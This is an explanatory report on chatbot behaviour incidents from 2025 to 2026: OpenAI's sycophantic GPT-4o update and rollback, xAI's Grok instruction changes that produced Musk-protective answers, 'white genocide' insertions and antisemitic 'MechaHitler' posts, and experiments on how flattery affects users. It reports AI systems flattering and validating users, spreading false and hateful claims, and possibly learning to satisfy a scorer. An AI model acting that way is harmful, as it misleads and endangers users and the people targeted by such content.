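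The people in the test also couldn't easily notice a pattern, because someone who reads that their idea is brilliant can't see that other people are getting the same praise. After the full release, users could compare screenshots, which probably helps to explain why the public complained about a version that the test group had liked. The complaints came from the most vocal users, though, and most users may have continued to like it. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that some people had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality while others had cringed at it.

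### Approval against the testers' judgement

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update despite their concerns because its test results were good. A week later, it called that decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the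 team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. The company wrote in May that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack channel was not part of the formal testing. But if the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than "slightly off", and OpenAI played it down. Their account is partly anonymous and came months later, so it does not settle the matter.

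OpenAI had reasonable grounds for siding with the users. A few specialists can be wrong about what hundreds of millions of people want, and a company that let its designers overrule every popular change would mostly serve their taste. OpenAI also had no measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

Still, ratings can accurately record what people like and be a poor guide to what helps them, and the testers' complaint was about this difference. A person with a poor business plan may enjoy hearing that it is genius and click the thumbs-up seconds later, then lose money on it months afterwards, when nobody is collecting ratings. Waiting would probably have done little harm, too. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, and neither account gives an urgent reason to release HH that week.

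OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the update. By April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. An OpenAI spokeswoman told reporters that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Some surely do, but people may also return because it flatters them, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's technologists asked who had authorised the release. OpenAI did not name anyone in either of its two explanations.

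### The version OpenAI restored

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Altman wrote on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, so he was blaming at least one update before HH as well. There had also been private warnings in March, when he and other OpenAI leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's public statement nevertheless described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with HH, but users learned nothing from it about the older problem.

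OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the new model in August, gives sycophancy scores for a set of messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and August, to its instructions for making images, so the score of 0.145 is very likely for GG with the system prompt that OpenAI had adjusted. OpenAI gave no score for HH, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed, only that a good deal remained.

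HH was an abrupt but short-lived change, so it falls short of a step change. GG's milder sycophancy lasted much longer, remaining in ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, until GPT-5 replaced that model in August. Some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o then wanted it back.

### How many people it reached

OpenAI has not said how many people used HH, but it said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the update was fully or partly live for about four days.

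The first step is to estimate how many weekly users open ChatGPT within a particular four days. Someone who uses it on only one day a week, chosen at random, has a 4 in 7 chance of doing so. For someone who uses it on *k* days, the chance is 1 − C(3, *k*)/C(7, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of *n*. Not all of these people would have encountered the update, because people who weren't logged in may have got a smaller model and paying users could choose from six other models. The table assumes that between 80% and 95% had at least one answer from the default model.

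| Days of use per week | Chance of use within four days | People who met the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 230–270 million |
| 2 | 86% | 340–410 million |
| 3 | 97% | 390–460 million |

A fair estimate is therefore that 230 to 460 million people used the updated model. Counting only the three days or so before the Sunday patch lowers the range to about 170 to 420 million. The true figure could be lower, since the rollout and the rollback were gradual and two of the days fell on a weekend. It could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out people who used the model through other companies' products, which could access it under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", as The Decoder noted.

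A user could receive answers from the updated model without being harmed or even noticing the change. If 300 million people each received ten answers, every percentage point that the update added to the share of flattering ones would mean 30 million more of them. Most were probably harmless, like an undeserved compliment on a recipe. OpenAI worried more about people asking for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier. It acknowledged a responsibility that comes with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". Technologists at Georgetown Law asked whether the company ever told the people who had received such advice that it came from a faulty version.

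### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI's two explanations contained about a dozen promises, some of which are easy to check. The company promised a choice of default personalities, and by late 2025 users could pick styles such as "candid" or "quirky". It also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and in September 2025 it revised the Model Spec partly in response to public input.

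OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Its release notes did become more informative. In June 2025, OpenAI reported there that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The next day, it warned that an improved voice feature might occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. In March 2026, it announced a reduction in teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

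OpenAI has not followed this practice consistently. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, and accidentally shortened it at a third. It disclosed this in the notes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it corrected the accidental change. Several entries from 2026 also list improvements but no limitations.

There is less evidence of the promised "alpha" phase, in which interested users could opt in to test a model before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions pre-release feedback from nearly 200 "early-access partners", but partners are not the same as ordinary users who volunteer. OpenAI had promised the phase only "in some cases", so it has not clearly broken its promise.

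OpenAI began testing for sycophancy, as it had promised. It had also promised to refine its training to steer models away from flattery, which is harder. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix for chatbots that are too eager to please. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that a full remedy would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal.

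The results count against Shear's view that flattery is "just the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, since OpenAI still ran such tests and sycophancy fell. But if OpenAI used similar scoring to train and test the model, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, which would repeat the weakness of the April A/B test in a milder form. The system card does not explain how much the two kinds of scoring overlapped, and outsiders had no way to check. Georgetown Law's brief had criticised OpenAI a week earlier for not arranging independent verification of its fixes.

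Public reporting on sycophancy has also become less consistent. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, a related problem. But *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the default models it introduced that August, has no section on sycophancy. The company may well still test for it internally, but without published scores, nobody outside can tell whether the 2025 improvement has lasted.

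OpenAI's most important promise was to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It is also the hardest to verify, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace. The closest thing to a test is in the August 2026 report. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the failure rate tripled. OpenAI released the new model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

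As in April 2025, OpenAI had a warning from one kind of test and reassurance from live users. But the 2026 live trials are much better evidence, because they measured bad answers and not just approval. OpenAI also published the unfavourable result and promised to keep monitoring. Outsiders could dispute the decision on launch day, whereas in 2025 they learned about the testers' doubts a week after the release.

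OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on feedback. It has not published how it measures that. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. The memo he linked to set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

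## 2025: changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, xAI blamed three faults in its chatbot Grok on a few lines of plain English in its instructions. In February, Grok ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, and in July it praised Hitler. OpenAI's problem with flattery that year came from GPT-4o's weights, which people can't read the way they can read written instructions.

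Musk owns xAI and the social network X. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk presents it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. People can chat with Grok privately or tag @grok under a post on X. When tagged, Grok replies in public, often in fewer than 450 characters. Everyone who reads the thread sees the reply, including people who have never chosen to use an AI assistant.

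### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within a week, users asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and looked at its "thought process", the reasoning it displays alongside an answer. There they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. In a post quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he wrote that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

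Babuschkin took the episode as proof that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see Grok's prompts. Users did expose the instruction within days, which would have been much harder if xAI had hidden it. But by Babuschkin's own account, one employee could change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner without anyone else's approval. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, critics also contrasted the protection of Musk's reputation with Grok 3's permissiveness about weapons of mass destruction.

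It is unclear whether Grok's earlier answers came back when xAI removed the line. Nolan asked Grok the question, and it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though he was "not the top dog". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the answers stayed softer than before. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected extra training or some other hidden control.

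That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Grok searches X and the web as it answers, so the material it draws on changes from week to week. xAI had also separately patched Grok that February, after it answered that both men deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose any controls beyond the prompt.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

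At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the public @grok account. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

For several hours that day, Grok brought up South Africa in replies about other things. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. It responded similarly to someone who asked about a picture of a dog. When people objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern. The claim, which Musk had often promoted, is false. Czopek pointed out that there is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored killings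 of white farmers.

xAI restored the previous prompt but did not disclose the wording of the change. The only version comes from Grok, which told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". The article that relays this, *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, adds that Grok is not a reliable witness.

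Grok's public replies match the second half of that wording better than the first. An unconditional line about South Africa reaches the model with every question, even one about a dog. But when asked about a pitcher's pay, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had described it as imagined. If Grok quoted its instructions correctly, they controlled the subject of its replies much better than the opinion. The model had learned from a great deal of text that contradicts the claim, and a sentence in the prompt did not erase what it had learned.

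The next day Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly also called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. xAI did not confirm the connection. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

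xAI also did not name the person responsible. It wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). So by May a second person was supposed to approve such edits, and someone had bypassed that rule. The early hour of the edit made many people suspect Musk himself, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Musk grew up in South Africa, and Grok had often contradicted him on immigration and transgender people, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These facts give some reason for suspicion, but the time of an edit is very weak evidence of who made it, and nothing public identifies Musk or anyone else.

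xAI promised three reforms. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could inspect them. It would add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch what its automated systems missed.

### July: a weekend update and 16 hours of antisemitic posts

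In June, Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Some replies were plainly false, such as that second-hand smoke is not real. On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

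That Sunday, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

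At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI made another change, to code that ran "upstream" of the public account, meaning before the model received the request. According to xAI, the update accidentally restored retired instructions on how Grok should interpret posts on X.

A troll account with the surname Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok pointed out the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota politician. Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

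The posts were public and easy to notice. xAI wrote that it saw "undesired responses" on Tuesday morning. During the day it deleted the published line about politically incorrect claims. It disabled the account 16 hours after the code change, which would be about 3 p.m. Pacific. For a while Grok replied only with pictures, and then those stopped too. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission.

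xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. It had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes, and had traced the fault to three lines, which Engadget reproduced:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to "offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
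- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

These lines would work together badly on X, where the model receives the thread along with the question. If the thread is full of neo-Nazi jokes, a reply that reflects its tone will be another one, and an instruction to be engaging makes a refusal less likely. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next request comes with even more of these jokes. xAI removed the retired code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

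### How well xAI's explanation holds up

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *No, Grok, No* contains one piece of evidence in xAI's favour. He wrote that by all reports only the public account had gone wrong, while the private Grok behaved normally. If both ran on the same model, the weights cannot be the whole cause, and something in the public account's instructions or in the posts it was reading must have contributed.

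Musk first gave a narrower explanation, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Many users did goad Grok, and some may have hidden instructions in their posts that a screenshot would not show. But Engadget found that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, so manipulation explains only part of what happened.

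In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison, the programmer who had compared ChatGPT's prompts in April, first guessed that the published line about politically incorrect claims and the one about media bias had caused the problem. xAI deleted the first line on 8 July, but a week later the prompt again permitted such claims, now provided they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", wording quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok did not go back to praising Hitler, which suggests that the published line was not enough on its own to cause the behaviour, although the comparison is imperfect because xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

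The published line that xAI deliberately gave Grok on the Sunday still matters because it is close to the first of the three retired lines, which told Grok not to mind offending people who are politically correct. xAI apologised for the effects of the retired wording and within days restored a version of the published line. xAI's statement about retired code also does not cover the partisan answers about Democrats, which came before most of the antisemitic ones.

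The weakest part of xAI's account is its claim, quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Nobody replaced the weights on Monday night, so the claim is true in that sense, but an instruction's effect depends on the model that follows it. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small prompt change cannot push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies. If he is right, xAI had trained Grok to resist such things much less than other companies had trained their models. Mowshowitz was likewise "very confident" that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and presumed that xAI had also been altering the model through further training.

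Such training could plausibly go wrong. Cooper (2025) described research in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The model seems to have learned to be harmful in general, rather than just to write bad code. Cooper argued that training a model to be "anti-woke" would likewise activate its associations with racism and cruelty. That is too strong as a general rule, since a model can presumably learn conservative positions from careful examples, but it is a reasonable worry about crude training. Musk's remarks suggest that he thought changing the prompt was not enough. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, he had called the data behind other companies' models "garbage" and planned to retrain Grok.

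The retired instructions probably triggered the behaviour, and the model's weak resistance probably made it so extreme. Neither Bicking nor Mowshowitz tested the three lines on another company's model, and xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so nobody outside the company can say how much the instructions and the model each contributed.

A smaller version of the problem returned within days. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". Grok 4 was also looking up Musk's views on subjects such as Gaza. On 15 July xAI changed the prompt to address both problems, as Willison (2025) recorded. xAI told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead of Musk's stated beliefs, and not to trust web results about its own identity.

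### The May reforms two months later

All three reforms were in place, or should have been, when the July posts began.

Publishing the prompts helped a little, because reporters could read the lines added that weekend before the worst posts appeared, and could see that xAI had deleted one of them on the Tuesday. But Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Someone at xAI had to copy each new prompt to GitHub by hand, so the public version could differ from the running one. Willison recommended publishing the prompts automatically, but that would still show only the text xAI chose to include, and the July instructions came from code elsewhere in the system. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, still has a public page for Grok's prompts.

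The extra review was meant to catch a lone employee editing a prompt, which is what xAI said had happened in February and May. In July, the instructions arrived through a code update. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed it, or whether a reviewer could have seen that it would change what Grok read. A review also would not stop a change that the company wants. Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

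Round-the-clock monitoring performed worst. The change went live at 11 p.m., and xAI says it first noticed the trouble the next morning. Even if it noticed just before noon, another three hours passed before it disabled the account. A team watching public posts should not need hours to react to praise for Hitler, though there may have been little to see overnight and engineers need some time to decide whether to switch off a product. Deleting one line of the prompt while leaving the account running was a poor first response.

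### The image-editing release of winter 2025–26

The next big Grok scandal followed a product change that let people edit photographs with Grok. Many used it to make sexualised images of real people. The New York Times' *Musk's chatbot flooded X* (2026), published on 22 January, reported estimates of millions of sexualised images within days. Later restrictions curbed them. Unlike a faulty prompt, which changes the answers of people who asked for something else, this release gave users what they requested and harmed the people in the photographs, who could not protect themselves by avoiding Grok or changing a setting. There was no earlier behaviour to restore, so the remedy, as with Gemini's pictures in 2024, was to remove some of the tool's abilities.

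### How far the answers moved

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test that gave a better picture of how Grok's ordinary answers had changed than screenshots of its worst ones could. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface. Each time they attached one of the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This recreated older versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*.

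When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". On 8 July it wrote that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

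By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right overall, but not on every topic. Answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

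The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant in mid-2025 came mainly from the prompt. It is less certain that the prompt caused every step of the July shift. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 midway through that week, so unless the Times used a single model throughout, the new weights may explain some of the shift. The test also left out the threads that the public account reads before it replies, which mattered a great deal in July.

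An update can also change the model itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared two releases by running the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July. A simulated user revealed a view on abortion over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each release had 50 conversations with each kind of user. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

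| Simulated user | Grok 3, average score | Grok 4.3, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 4.7 at first, 3.9 after two presses |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3 gave liberals and conservatives roughly the answers they wanted. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives, but it gave liberals answers slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. It gave moderate conservatives answers closer to the centre than Grok 3 had, so the change was not a uniform move to the right.

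The averages cover only answers that took a position, and both releases usually avoided taking one. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers until it was pressed a second time. It then answered mostly liberals, including 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate ones. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often when pressed, including 62% of moderate conservatives by the second press. Counting each refusal as a neutral 5 hides most of the difference between the two releases, because the average then changes only from 5.10 to 4.72.

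Timoneda cautions that the data can't show whether xAI intended the change. The change fits Musk's public statements, but it could also be a side effect of other training decisions. The comparison covers one issue, and the Grok 3 conversations came from an archive that predated the study's registered plan.

Even so, the two measurements suggest that the source of Grok's slant has changed. In 2025, Grok answered much like its rivals when it ran without its public prompt. Timoneda's test of Grok 3 is consistent with that, since the model bent towards liberals and conservatives alike. Grok 4.3 treated the two sides differently when Timoneda reached it through the programming interface, where the instructions for the X account should not apply. If the slant is now in the weights, reading the published prompts will not reveal it. Anyone looking for it would have to test each release and save the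 results, because releases can become unavailable, as Grok 3 has.

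## How users were affected by GPT-4o's agreeableness and its removal

Tests of an assistant's answers, such as those of Grok, do not measure how the answers affect readers. Researchers have studied these effects most closely for flattery. GPT-4o remained fairly sycophantic after the April 2025 rollback. OpenAI replaced it that August with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users protested, and some said they were grieving.

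### Experiments with flattering assistants

In the main experiments on sycophancy, researchers usually instruct an ordinary model to agree with people. They did not test the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which was its most extreme, so their results apply better to GPT-4o's everyday manner.

The best-known experiments are from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* appeared in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in an average of 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

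The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the supportive replies came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the criticised update. In the third experiment, participants talked to GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past, and the model had instructions either to approve or to disapprove of their actions. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table compares people who got approval with people who got criticism.

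| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed people's judgements of the dispute. Labelling replies as AI-written would therefore probably not protect readers.

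These are large effects for one reply or one conversation, but the comparison probably exaggerates them. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is not how a normal assistant behaves. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of the paper's studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with an assistant. After one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. This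 result doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but it is a reason to expect smaller effects in ordinary use.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and people with the sycophantic assistant did not spend less time with others. Many people had used GPT-4o for months, much longer than the study lasted.

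Flattery can also harm practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

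Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some blamed their own questions for its poor advice. The study was small and its results varied widely. The researchers also encouraged students to suggest their own explanations, because in early trials the two chatbots behaved similarly when people only asked what was wrong. The danger is therefore mainly to people who already have a wrong idea and ask for help with it.

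Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included choosing investments and deciding how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat with an ordinary model or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

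The probable explanation is that the model still supplied useful facts, and people who expected some flattery discounted it. Extra sycophancy weakened the effect, but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. If so, flattery does the most harm when there is more of it than users are used to, as there can be after a sudden update. Someone who had learned by March 2025 how much of ChatGPT's praise to ignore would have ignored too little of it in late April. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include an update and its tasks were very different from a family quarrel or a mental breakdown.

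Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people want to be flattered. In the *Science* experiments, participants who got approval were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated the most sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like roughly the amount of flattery that ordinary models provide. If so, a company that makes its assistant less agreeable is likely to get complaints even when the change is good for users.

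### What case reports and lawsuits can show

The most serious allegations about sycophantic assistants concern delusions, self-harm and suicide. These allegations come from news reports and lawsuits, including one against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, because no ethical experiment could test them. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing their participants.

A saved conversation can show what an assistant wrote to a person in crisis, how long they talked, and whether the assistant suggested getting help. This is enough to establish that a dangerous answer was possible. A lawsuit may also reveal a company's internal records. But a complaint is one side's account until a court has tested its claims, and lawyers choose the worst passages.

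Individual cases cannot show how often such harm happens or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cautions that people who are already unwell may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and that something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both the illness and the heavy use. ChatGPT also had so many users that many thousands of them would have been in crisis during the April update regardless of what ChatGPT wrote.

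Blaming a particular update is harder still. A long conversation can run across several versions of a model, so an investigator would have to identify which version wrote each message and find out how another version would have answered. Researchers have since compared model versions on delusional conversations, which helps show how another version would have answered but not which version wrote a given message.

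Larger studies of real users have had mixed results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used years of Reddit posts to compare people who took up companion apps with similar people who did not. The app users later wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed grief more openly and focused more on other people. Those apps are designed for companionship, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT.

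### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) reports that ordinary ChatGPT accounts lost GPT-4o as soon as they received the new model, and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. People who had chatted with GPT-4o for months returned to the same conversation and got answers in a different style.

Users began complaining within hours of GPT-4o's removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Speakers of other languages were also distressed. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model again.

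Altman gave way the next day, 8 August, writing that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide for how long. By 12 August all paying users could select the model again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Free users had to stay with GPT-5. Altman conceded that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

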